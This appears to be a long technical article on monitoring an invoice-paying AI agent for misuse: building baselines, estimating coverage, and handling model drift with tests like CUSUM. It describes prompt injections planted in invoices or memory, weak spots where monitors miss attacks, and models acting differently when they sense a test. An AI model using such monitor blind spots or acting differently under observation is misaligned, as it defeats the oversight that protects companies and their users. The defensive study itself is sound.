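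Testing a detector on familiar tasks can be fair. The invoice agent does the same kind of work every day, and a baseline built from its own history is supposed to benefit from that. But the company still couldn't count on 0.898, because RAS-Eval has about 47 attacked sessions for each task, and a random division also puts close variants of the same attack in both the training and test data. To test a detector on unfamiliar attacks against familiar tasks, the company would have to use the same tasks in both sets but keep all variants of an attack in one set.

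Another problem with comparing metadata and content is that the normal sessions came from eight language models, but the attacked sessions all came from one, GLM-4-Flash. A detector might therefore recognise that model's style instead of the attack. Zavrak tested whether metadata could identify which normal sessions came from GLM-4-Flash and got an AUROC of 0.41, no better than guessing. Zavrak did not run the same test for content, and had too few normal GLM-4-Flash sessions to repeat the experiment with that model alone.

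The check therefore supports the metadata result but leaves the content result open to doubt. Some of the improvement from 0.64 to 0.89 could come from the way GLM-4-Flash writes its arguments. The study doesn't establish how much content helps, but it probably does help, because the attacks in RAS-Eval mostly changed arguments and responses while the pattern of calls stayed the same.

Content was also much less useful for detecting small changes. In one repetition, a content detector caught 87% of attacks that changed both the arguments and the responses, but only 37% of the 57 attacks that changed the arguments alone. Zavrak suggests that replacing a single value, such as a file path, may change the meaning of the text so little that it looks like normal variation. Replacing one supplier's account number with another would be a similar change, so for the invoice agent, an exact comparison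 with the supplier directory would be more reliable than a comparison of meanings.

Information about how calls were connected made little difference. The best neural network that used the connections had an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.896 for one that did not. XGBoost did better than either, at 0.975, using only averages and maximums of the content. This is consistent with the benefit Liu and colleagues found from execution units, because half of their abnormal runs used an unfamiliar sequence of calls.

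### What each detector learns from

Of the three systems, only TraceAegis builds its baseline solely from the agent's own normal runs. Zavrak's review of earlier work calls TraceAegis supervised, but the only supervision it needs is for someone to establish that the past runs were normal. It doesn't need examples of attacks.

| Detector | Normal runs it learns from | Attacks it learns from |
|---|---|---|
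| TraceAegis | runs of the agent it monitors | none |
| Agent-Sentry | runs of the agents in the test | labelled injections into the same agents |
| Zavrak's detectors | sessions from eight language models, pooled | labelled attacks on one language model |

*TrajAD*, a detector for agents that invent parameters or get stuck in loops, also needs labelled examples, according to Zavrak. The invoice company's history contains thousands of normal payments but may contain no successful attacks. To train Agent-Sentry or one of Zavrak's detectors, the company would have to stage attacks on its own agent or get examples from elsewhere.

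Training a detector on example runs from a different system may not help. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained several detectors on one benchmark, AgentDrift, and tested them on another, AgentDojo. The detectors' AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. One of them reached 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo, so the attacks in that benchmark were not inherently hard to detect. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, their attacks and how their creators generated the runs, and the features the detectors had learned from AgentDrift did not carry over to AgentDojo.

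Abbasi and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliar tools alone by hiding some tool names during testing without changing the tasks. When the detectors recognised fewer than about half of the calls, those that had done best with familiar tools did worse than the others. Training with some tool names hidden largely removed this effect. The researchers did not run TraceAegis, Agent-Sentry or Zavrak's detectors, so the results don't show that these would fail in the same way. Their audit lists TraceAegis among the systems whose developers had not tested them under changed conditions.

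A language model that judged each action against the user's request did transfer, with an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, though it had not trained on either benchmark. The judge in Agent-Sentry's third layer may have a similar advantage over the first-layer classifier, but its results depended heavily on the prompt.

A baseline built from an agent's own past runs avoids the problem of transfer at first, because it is used to monitor that same agent. The company would still need to stage attacks to measure how many the detector catches. If it also trains the detector on staged attacks, it should reserve some kinds of attack for testing. For example, it could train on invoices with planted instructions and test on invoices with a false account number in the normal field.

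## Building the first baseline

On the day the invoice agent starts work, the company has no past runs to compare its behaviour with. It can start recording at once, but it then faces three further problems:

- The early runs cover only some of the agent's legitimate tasks.
- The agent may handle the same request differently each time.
- The recorded runs may already contain misuse or mistakes, which the baseline would treat as normal.

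Software that monitors people usually observes a new user for a while before it raises alerts. Microsoft's check for atypical travel has a learning period of 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. If Dana logs in once each working day, she reaches both limits in two weeks. An agent that processes 20 invoices a day, one per run, completes ten runs by lunchtime. If the agent does something in one run out of 20, there is a 60% chance that it won't appear in those ten runs. The company therefore needs to measure the agent's learning period in runs rather than days, and decide how many runs are enough.

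### How many runs the company needs

Suppose one invoice in 200 comes with a credit note, so the agent has to pay less than the invoice states. If p is the probability that a run includes a credit note, the chance that n runs include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one, this has to be 0.05 or less:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

With p = 1/200, the result is 597.6, so the company needs 598 runs.

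| How often the behaviour occurs | Runs needed to see it once with 95% probability | Working days at 20 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 20 | 59 | 3 |
| 1 run in 200 | 598 | 30 |
| 1 run in 2,000 | 5,990 | 300 |

These numbers apply to a single behaviour. If ten unrelated behaviours each occur in one run out of 200, 598 runs have only about a 60% chance of including all ten. The company would need about 1,050 runs to raise that chance to 95%. It would also learn little about what is usual from one example. To see at least five credit notes with 95% probability, it would need about 1,830 runs.

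The formula assumes that every run is equally likely to show the behaviour and that runs are independent. Real invoices often break both assumptions. The annual insurance premium falls due in December, so 598 runs in March and April will not include it. If the company gives the new agent only simple invoices at first, the early runs will contain fewer credit notes than later ones. If one supplier sends 30 similar invoices in a batch, they add much less information than 30 invoices from different suppliers.

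### Estimating what is still missing

The company doesn't have a list of every rare task, so it can't look up p for each one. The Good-Turing estimate avoids this problem by using the patterns that have occurred exactly once. According to *STADS* (2018), which applies the estimate to software testing, Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes.

Suppose the company records 300 runs and describes each by its order of calls and type of payee. If 24 of the runs have a combination that appears in no other run, the estimated chance that the next run will show a new combination is 24 / 300, or 8%.

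Of the 300 runs, 24 showed a pattern that appeared in no other run. If any of those 24 had come last, its pattern would have been new. If the next run comes from the same mixture of work, it should have about the same 8% chance of showing a new pattern. At 20 runs a day, that is about 1.6 unfamiliar runs a day, so a detector that flagged every unfamiliar pattern would still cause frequent false alarms.

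The estimate in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) requires independent observations from one unchanging distribution. It doesn't measure the chance of an attack, because an attacker doesn't choose actions at random from the agent's normal work. Repeating ten test invoices 30 times each would also give a misleading result, because few patterns would occur only once even though the company would have learned nothing about other invoices.

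A single run can also show several patterns, such as a new payee and a new order of calls. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) makes the same point about test inputs. The company should therefore count the runs that contain at least one unique pattern, rather than the patterns themselves, so that a run with three unique patterns counts once.

Even if the assumptions hold, 300 runs give only a rough figure. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's expected squared error at about 0.618/n at most in the worst case. For 300 runs, that is a typical error of up to 4.5 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 4% or 12%.

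The estimate also depends on what the company counts as a pattern. If the pattern includes the invoice number, every run is new and the estimate is 100%. If it includes only the order of calls, the estimate may be close to zero even when most payees are still unfamiliar. It would be best to calculate separate estimates for call orders, payees and any other features the detector uses.

### Identical requests, different runs

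Some of the variety in the record comes from the agent rather than its tasks. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), Yagubyan ran each of 19 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, ten times with each of six language models. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any differences between runs came from the models.

Yagubyan measured how closely two runs agreed in the order of their tool calls and in the arguments of those calls. Order similarity is calculated by dividing the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other by the length of the longer sequence, then subtracting the result from 1. If the invoice agent fetches, matches, requests approval and pays in one run but skips the matching in another, the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Argument similarity is the share of distinct name-value pairs that appear in both calls. Two payments with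 the same payee and amount but different dates share two of four distinct pairs, so their similarity is 0.5.

Agreement averaged 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. Over ten repetitions of a task, models averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 different tool sequences. Vague requests, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, reduced agreement in arguments to 0.52, compared with 0.72 for the other tasks. A company can therefore reduce variation in its baseline by giving the agent more precise tasks.

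Yagubyan found no significant relation between failure and variation in arguments, and concluded that such variation is harmless. This is plausible for the wording of a search query but not for an account number, which needs an exact comparison.

An agent's behaviour can also change within a session. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents behave less safely before they have completed a few routine tasks, and recommends five to ten such tasks as a warm-up. If the company starts a new session for each invoice, every run falls in this early phase. If it later switches to 50 invoices per session, those earlier runs may no longer be a good guide to the agent's normal behaviour. The company should record each run's position in its session.

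### When the learning period is not clean

Suppose that, before the company introduced the agent, a dishonest supplier had started charging the company for paper that never arrives. The agent pays this supplier every month, in the usual order and with a manager's approval. So the baseline lists the supplier as a normal payee, and the next false invoice matches it.

Excessive permissions cause the same problem. The invoice agent in the earlier example read payroll files only to find out who approves invoices. If it did so throughout the learning period, an attacker could later use it to read the same files without triggering an alarm. Comparing an agent with its own past can reveal changes in its behavior, but not behavior that was bad from the start.

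Mistakes enter the baseline the same way. In Yagubyan's experiment, 77.1% of runs met the criteria for a correct result. A baseline built from all the runs would include the faulty ones, nearly a quarter of the total, as normal behavior.

*Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (2024) reports that developers of detectors typically assume their training data is clean, even though an attack may go unnoticed while they collect it. AWS tells operators to establish an agent's baseline "during normal operation", but none of the seven steps in its guidance includes a check that operation was normal.

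*ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) detects attacks on enterprise networks, not on AI agents. It learns how programs with a given name usually behave, so it can raise an alarm if a program called `nginx`, a web server, starts searching through files. Yan and colleagues explicitly assume a short period without attacks in which to learn these profiles. They acknowledge that this is difficult if a company has few past records or suspects that someone has already broken in.

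Researchers tested ProvAgent on records of exercises in which testers attacked computer systems. The organisers documented those attacks, so researchers can tell which activity was harmless. A company has no such documentation for the past activity on its own systems.

ProvAgent tolerates a little contamination. For each program name, it represents past behaviour as points in space and draws a boundary around their centre. In the best setting, the boundary has to include at least 98% of the points, so up to six of 300 invoice agent runs could fall outside. The boundary could exclude six fraudulent runs if they were further from the centre than all the others, but if 30 runs were fraudulent, it would have to include at least 24 of them. It can also exclude rare harmless runs, such as the annual insurance payment, just as dropping outliers can in TraceAegis.

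Generating more data from the recorded runs doesn't help either. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) warns that making variations of training examples can also spread any contamination in them. It adds that neural networks easily memorise harmful patterns during training, and recommends cleaning the data first.

The invoice company can check its runs against evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as delivery records, bank statements and the supplier directory. The coverage formula also gives the number of runs to check. If one run in 200 over a long period were fraudulent, a random sample of 598 runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one fraud. If the company checked such a sample and found none, it could be fairly confident that fraud was rarer than one run in 200, provided that its checks would detect a fraud.

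### Test runs as a substitute for history

The company could instead generate a history in isolated test environments, as Yan and colleagues suggest, before the agent handles real invoices. Nobody outside the company can tamper with these runs, and the company can include an insurance premium or a credit note without waiting for one to arrive. Test runs are also quick. The 512 sandbox runs that Luo and colleagues used for each benchmark would take about 3.6 hours if run one after another, while the invoice agent would need more than five weeks to process that many real invoices.

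Realistic tests are hard to make. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues write in *Casting out Demons* that anyone training an anomaly detector must choose between realistic data, which usually contain attacks, and artificial data, which may not resemble the place where the detector will work. The invoice company would choose the mixture of test invoices itself, so the test runs could not show how many payments a day are normal. The runs would also include only the rare cases that someone thought of.

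Simulated people are another source of error. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared users simulated by 31 language models with 451 real users. The simulated users made the tasks easier and raised the agents' success rates. Their feedback was uniformly positive, whereas real users also expressed dissatisfaction. If a simulated manager approves every request from the invoice agent, the first refusal by a real manager will produce a run unlike any in the baseline.

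The error isn't always in the same direction, so the company cannot simply correct for it. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated users overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. Agents also failed in different ways with simulated users than with real ones.

The agent's model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs of such recognition in GPT-5.2 roughly a hundred to a thousand times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real use. In simulations designed to resemble real use, the rates were within 2.6 times those in real use. The company should therefore copy the format and content of real invoices as closely as possible.

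### Histories of similar agents

A software vendor may already have thousands of runs from other customers' invoice agents. Yan and colleagues suggest reusing profiles from similar environments, but the evidence on how well this works for AI agents is mixed.

*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) tested detectors for backdoors, harmful behaviours that an attacker has built into an agent. Detectors trained on runs of one language model were right 92.7% of the time on that model but only 49.2% on others, no better than guessing.

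Two later studies had better results. *OpenClawBench* (2026) tested a detector of faulty runs on a model absent from the detector's training data. The F1 was 0.767, compared with 0.793 when the training data included that model. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) used four models' runs on the same tasks to build a single map of which tool call can follow which. The map fitted all four models, which differed only in how often they took each path. However, this doesn't show that the map would fit a model whose runs weren't used to build it, and a map that accepts every harmless run might also accept harmful ones.

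The studies measured different things, so they don't settle the question. One possible explanation is that the order of steps carries over between models better than how often each step occurs. Different tools and tasks seem to be a larger obstacle than different models. When Abbasi and colleagues moved a detector to another benchmark without changing its threshold, it flagged 22.4% of harmless runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones.

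For the invoice company, another customer's history could supply the usual order of fetching, matching, approval and payment, but not the payees, because companies have different suppliers. That history may also contain a fault common to all customers. For example, if the vendor gave every customer's agent access to payroll files, that access would look normal in all their histories.

### A statement of the agent's purpose

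The company knows what it wants the agent to do before the first run. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a Microsoft study from November, turn this knowledge into a reference for detecting misuse. They call it an intent profile and build it from three sources:

1. the organisation's policies, such as a rule that every payment needs approval;
2. a description of the agent's role, including its responsibilities and when it has to involve a person;
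3. the developer's configuration, including the agent's instructions, tools and sources of information.

A language model extracts the relevant constraints and arranges them under five headings. The profile for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Heading | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | pay valid supplier invoices correctly and on time |
| Functions | match invoices with orders, request approval, schedule payments |
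| Tools | use `schedule_payment` only after approval and for at most $5,000 |
| Data | invoices, purchase orders and the supplier directory, but not payroll |
| Boundaries | refer changed bank details to a manager |

If the sources conflict, organisational policy takes precedence over the role description, which takes precedence over the configuration. For example, if company policy requires approval for all invoices but the developer's instructions let the agent skip it for urgent ones, the profile still requires approval. The current user's request is not one of the sources, because that user may be mistaken or dishonest.

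A second language model then compares each run with the profile. This can expose a fault that has existed from the start. If the invoice agent has always read payroll files, doing so looks normal compared with its history but violates the profile.

Copty and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo with four agents, all running on GPT-4o without defences. Their data contained 2,480 attacks that achieved their goal, 7,959 that failed and 97 runs without an attack. The monitors had to flag only the successful attacks. The table's last column is calculated from the published precision and the number of runs.

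| Monitor | AUROC | Successful attacks flagged | Other runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the run | 84.3% | 70.1% | about 11% |
| Also sees the agent's configuration | 89.7% | 91.4% | about 13% |
| AlignmentCheck, which compares the run with the user's request | 90.9% | 91.2% | about 1% |
| Also sees the intent profile | 94.9% | 93.3% | about 9% |

The profile gave the highest AUROC, 94.9% compared with 89.7% for the configuration alone. But the last two columns depend on a threshold of 0.5, and at that threshold AlignmentCheck caught almost as many attacks as the profile with far fewer false alarms. Copty and colleagues note that the monitors' scores are not on a common scale, so 0.5 may suit some monitors better than others. A company could choose a better threshold for the profile, but it would need harmless runs of its own agent. A statement of purpose therefore reduces the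 need for history but does not remove it.

The comparison also doesn't show exactly why the profile helped. The profile included limits on trusting tool output and on where arguments may come from, while the monitor with the configuration was given the agent's raw instructions and descriptive data. Some of the improvement over the configuration may therefore come from additional rules, although Copty and colleagues attribute it to the profile's structure.

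The study had only 97 runs without an attack, too few to establish how often the method would disturb ordinary work. Even a monitor that flagged none of them could have a true false-positive rate of 3%. AgentDojo also treats the user as trustworthy, so this test didn't cover employees who misuse an agent or ask for something outside its job. Copty and colleagues tested such requests separately on 887 artificial examples. The profile raised the average F1 from 45% to 79%, but the task was to classify requests, not to judge an agent's actions.

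They also assume that nobody has tampered with the policies or configuration. Authentic policies can still be incomplete or out of date. If the invoice company's policy doesn't mention insurers, the monitor may flag the December premium. And if the policy gives the agent access to payroll files by mistake, the profile will include the same mistake.

### A staged start for the invoice agent

No substitute gives the company everything it needs, so it should start with strict rules and rely more on the detector as evidence accumulates. The timetable below assumes 20 invoices a day.

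From the first day, the gateway blocks everything except the four tools. The agent may pay only accounts in the supplier directory, and every payment needs approval and must be below a low limit, such as $2,000. Employees handle larger invoices. These rules work without any history of the agent's behavior, and they limit how much harmful activity can occur during the learning period. Test runs with credit notes, insurance premiums and wrong quantities can show beforehand whether the rules block legitimate work.

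For the first 600 runs, or about six weeks, the company records complete traces. A monitor with a statement of the agent's purpose sends alerts but doesn't block anything. Someone outside the accounts team compares every payment with the order, the delivery record and the bank statement. The baseline excludes runs with fraud or mistakes and runs in which the agent used a permission it didn't need. Reviewers also examine each pattern that occurred only once, because it could be a rare task or an attack.

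**For the next 300 runs, or about three weeks,** the company stops adding to the baseline and lets the detector send alerts, still without blocking. This tests the baseline on runs that it doesn't contain. The company should trust it only if it meets criteria that were fixed in advance:

- The learning period included at least one month end, and the company did not change the agent's configuration during either period.
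- Reviewers checked all 600 learning runs and removed every run with misuse or a mistake.
- At most three of the 300 new runs were harmless but showed a pattern missing from the baseline.
- The detector flagged every staged fraud in a set that the company prepared beforehand, including a burst of small payments to a new payee.

If exactly three of the 300 runs are unfamiliar, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 2.6%, or roughly one run every two days. This again assumes that the runs are independent and the mix of work doesn't change. In the earlier example, an estimated 8% of runs were still unfamiliar, so that baseline would probably produce about 24 unfamiliar runs and fail the test. The company would then add the harmless patterns to the baseline and repeat the test with 300 new runs.

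Once the baseline passes, the company can let an alarm hold a payment until someone has reviewed it. It should continue with alerts alone at quarter ends and in December, which the learning period did not cover. The written rules remain in force throughout. If the agent later changes, the company may have to repeat part of the process.

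## Keeping the baseline valid when the agent changes

The invoice agent's baseline can go out of date. A month after the learning period, the provider may have updated the model, the company may have new suppliers, or someone may have edited the instructions. Drift is any change in an agent's normal behaviour over time. If a detector ignores drift, it raises more and more false alarms, but adapting too readily can lead it to treat an attack as normal.

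### What can change, and what the company can see

| What changes | Example for the invoice agent | Can the company see the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the provider points an unchanged name at a newer version | only if the provider reports the version |
| Provider's servers | a fault corrupts some of the model's output | usually not |
| Instructions | a second approval for changed bank details | yes |
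| Surrounding software | a new default for how long the model reasons | yes for its own software, often not for a vendor's |
| Tools | the bank's service returns errors in a new format | a new tool description yes, a change inside the service no |
| Memory | the agent saves a note about a supplier's preferred payment date | yes, if the company stores the memory |
| Permissions | the agent loses access to payroll files | yes |
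| Users | the sales team starts sending requests | yes, if the log names the person behind each run |
| Tasks | a larger share of invoices comes from abroad | partly, by counting incoming invoices |

The configuration record described earlier covers most changes the company makes itself, but changes at the provider are harder to notice. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for managing agents at banks, points out that a provider's new release is not a change event inside the bank, so it does not trigger the bank's change control.

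The agent may change its memory in every run, so treating each saved note as a new configuration could invalidate the baseline each time. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for deploying language models, observe that users expect an assistant to remember a preference tomorrow, reflect a changed policy next week and keep the abilities someone tested last month. The company should log memory changes separately and save a copy of the memory with each run, so that an investigator can check whether a new note preceded a change in behaviour.

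### Evidence that hosted models change

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models are now obsolete, but the comparison still illustrates how unevenly an update can change behaviour. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4.

| Measure | March | June |
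|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified numbers as prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Wrote code that ran without editing and passed the tests | 52% | 10% |
| Wrote code that passed once extra text was removed | 52% | 70% |
| Gave the exact answer when working as a search agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |

Half of the numbers in the first row were prime, and the June version called almost every number composite, so it scored about as well as random guessing. It also no longer wrote out its steps when asked. In the coding test, the June version wrote better code but wrapped it in formatting marks that made it fail. Formatting also partly explains the search agent's improvement, because its software expected replies in a fixed format and the March version sometimes found the right answer but broke the format. A change this small could also alter the invoice agent's traces, for example if its software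 repeats every call it cannot read.

OpenAI offered the two versions as separate snapshots, so these results show what an update can do, not that a model changed while its name stayed the same. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) documented such a change in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They tested `gpt-5-chat-latest` in October 2025 and compared the results with those another project had obtained under the same name in August. In 14 conversations of 20 turns, a second model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-5 graded the replies for negative behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, and for positive behaviour, such as disagreement and referrals to help. The model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, and about the reverse in October.

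GPT-4o behaved about the same in both sets of tests, so a difference in procedure is a less likely explanation. But 14 conversations is a small sample, and none involved tool calls. According to OpenAI's documentation, the name points to whatever snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so developers had reason to expect changes. A company that wants a stable baseline should request a dated version wherever the provider offers one.

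A dated version still doesn't guarantee stable behaviour, because the provider's servers can malfunction. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that intermittently made Claude's responses worse in 2025. According to InfoQ (2025), one bug misrouted 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another corrupted the output of three models for several days, and the third, a compiler fault, affected a fourth model for almost two weeks.

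The software around the model can have the same effect. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports on three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between March and April. The model's weights did not change.

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April, according to The Decoder.
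- On 26 March, it released a caching optimisation that contained a bug.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to be less wordy. In combination with other changes to the instructions, this made the agent's code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later.

Each change affected different users at different times. Anthropic writes that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback and that its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. A customer with far less data could easily have missed them.

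Testers can also see a change where there was none. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave several Claude models 25 programming tasks. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they interpret as a sign of a silent change in the provider's infrastructure. But they also found that the same prompt could produce code that passed in one run and failed in another. If an unchanged model fails each task 10% of the time, the chance that it passes a given task and then fails it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. Across 25 tasks, the chance of this happening at least once is about 90%.

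### Measuring a model's disagreement with itself

Before claiming that a model has changed, a tester has to know how much its answers vary without any change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured this for one of their tests, an opinion survey. GPT-3.5 answered 27% of the questions differently in June than in March. When the researchers asked the same version twice, its answers differed on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Random variation therefore cannot account for most of the 27%.

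*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model, as a standard part of the measurement. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tests whether a model declines resources or access that its task doesn't require. Kaplan put every question to 40 model configurations twice. The two samples from an unchanged model typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a 3-point difference between last month's result and this month's would be no evidence of drift.

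The null test also helps establish how small a change the test can find. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as the smallest change that a test at the 5% significance level would find 80% of the time:

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

The factor of 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. With 30 questions, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, when it reasoned before answering. It was 6.5 points or more when the model answered directly, because its answers varied more. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. Better scoring would hardly help, since the program that scored the answers caused only 2% to 16% of the variability.

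The same calculation works for the invoice agent. Suppose it refers 10% of invoices to a manager with a question, and the company compares 300 runs before a suspected change with 300 runs after it. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 300), or about 2.4 points. The minimum detectable drift is about 7 points, so the company would probably miss a rise from 10% to 14%. To detect a change of 3.5 points, it would need 1,200 runs in each period, or 60 working days.

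The null test also has to use the same sample sizes as the real comparison. Narayanan and Nagaraj compare a baseline of 500 runs with the latest 100, so the random variation is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. Splitting the 500 baseline runs in half and comparing the halves sets the threshold too low, because the variation is then proportional to only 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. In their simulation, a threshold set this way flagged about 90% of unchanged agents in the highest risk tier instead of the intended 5%. They fixed the problem by repeatedly drawing random samples of 500 and 100 from the baseline runs.

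Even a precise test can miss a change if it uses the wrong settings. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B further on medical advice, 75% of which was subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. When both copies reasoned before answering, their shares of acceptable answers about resources and access differed by 1.2 points, well within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the copy trained on harmful advice scored 30 points lower. In another experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) hid about four-fifths of the difference.

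A company should therefore replay its tests with the agent's normal reasoning setting and again with reasoning off. If a vendor later lowers the reasoning effort, as Anthropic did in March, the agent could behave in real runs in ways the usual tests had missed. Kaplan deliberately caused the drift in two small models that answered questions in a chat, so the invoice company can copy the procedure but has to measure its own agent's variation.

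### Fixed and moving baselines

A fixed baseline keeps the data from the learning period, while a moving baseline replaces old runs with recent ones. Each has a serious weakness. Suppose the invoice agent reads 100 invoices a day, the number then grows by 2% a day, and the detector raises an alarm if the daily count is more than 20% above the baseline.

| Day | Reads | Above the original 100 | Above the mean of the previous seven days |
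|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 10% | 7% |
| 10 | 122 | 22% | 8% |
| 20 | 149 | 49% | 8% |
| 35 | 200 | 100% | 8% |

The count crosses the threshold on day 10 with the fixed baseline but never crosses it with the moving baseline. During steady growth, each day's count is always about 8% above the mean of the previous seven days. By day 35, the agent reads twice as many invoices as it did at the start, and the detector with the moving baseline has raised no alarm.

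If the company is growing, the moving baseline is right and the fixed one causes a false alarm every day from day 10. If a planted note in the agent's memory makes it copy a few more old invoices each day, the fixed baseline is right. The read counts are the same in both cases, but dividing them by the number of incoming invoices would distinguish the two. A fixed baseline for this ratio stays valid when the business grows.

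For measures without such a comparison, the company can use both a moving and a fixed baseline. The moving one detects sudden jumps, and the fixed one limits total drift. Someone should review the fixed baseline on set dates, such as once a quarter, and replace it only after finding the cause of any difference from current behaviour. The reviewer also has to be able to remove behaviour from the baseline if it turns out to be harmful, which TraceAegis's baseline doesn't allow.

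### Adding up small shifts

A threshold on single counts is also slow to detect a small, lasting shift. In the earlier example, the agent read an average of 40 invoices an hour, with a standard deviation of 8. If the average rises to 48 and stays there, a typical hour has a standard score of 1. With an alarm threshold of 3, the detector would take about 44 hours on average to raise an alarm.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, comes from industrial quality control and adds up small deviations over time. It starts at S₀ = 0 and updates the sum after each hour:

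Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the standard score for the latest hour, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 5. The formula subtracts k every hour and keeps the sum from falling below zero, so ordinary ups and downs mostly cancel out, while a lasting rise accumulates.

| Hour | Reads | z | z − 0.5 | S |
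|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 46 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 54 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 44 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 52 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 3.25 |
| 6 | 50 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 55 | 1.88 | 1.38 | 5.38 |

The sum exceeds 5 in the seventh hour, although no single hour scored as high as 2. If the hourly counts are independent and normally distributed, the test detects a rise to 48 in about 10 hours on average and gives a false alarm about once every 930 hours, or 23 working weeks. An alarm for single hours more than 3 standard deviations above the mean would give false alarms slightly more often. To detect a fall, such as a drop in the share of invoices the agent queries, the company needs a second sum that uses −z.

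Smaller shifts take much longer to detect. A rise of two reads an hour would take about 140 hours, and by then the agent would have made some 280 extra reads. Hourly counts will also cause more false alarms than these figures suggest, because busy hours cluster. Daily counts or the ratio of reads to incoming invoices would work better.

The mean and standard deviation have to come from the fixed baseline. With a seven-day moving mean, the rise from 40 to 48 would become part of the mean within a week, and the sum would stop growing. The company also can't learn from CUSUM why the average rose.

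### After a model change: rebuild or replay

When the company learns that the provider has changed the model, it can discard the baseline or test whether it still fits. Narayanan and Nagaraj require the first:

1. Suspend the agent immediately.
2. Declare the baseline invalid and delete the recent runs collected for comparison with it.
3. Repeat the agent's safety tests, build a new baseline and calculate a new threshold.
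4. Return the agent to service only if it passes.

The paper allows no exceptions for agents in the higher two of its three risk tiers, and a change to an agent's instructions triggers the same tests. The new baseline needs at least 500 sample runs in the highest tier, 200 in the middle one and 50 in the lowest. People have to review at least 10% of those runs.

The tier depends on a risk score, calculated as 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tool score. Suppose the company rates the impact of a wrong payment at 7 out of 10 and the agent's autonomy at 1 out of 5, because a manager approves every payment. The four tools score 8.5 if `request_approval` counts as a reversible action. The total is 0.6 × 7 × 1 + 0.4 × 8.5 = 7.6, and the middle tier begins at 15.2, so the invoice agent would need only 50 runs, even if the manager approves everything without reading it. With full autonomy, it would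 score 24.4 and need 200 runs.

For an agent in the highest tier, 500 sandbox runs of 25 seconds each take about three and a half hours, and reviewing 50 of them at ten minutes each takes a full working day. Employees would have to handle the invoices in the meantime. Rebuilding the baseline takes much longer if it has to come from real work. The invoice agent's staged start took nine weeks, so if the model changed every 13 weeks, the detector would be fully in use for only four of them. Misuse could also enter the baseline during each new learning period.

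Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their drift detector only in a simulation with artificial data and no model change. Their baseline also describes the agent's written reasoning, which is more likely than a list of payees to change with the model. Discarding everything therefore makes more sense for their baseline than for one built from tool calls.

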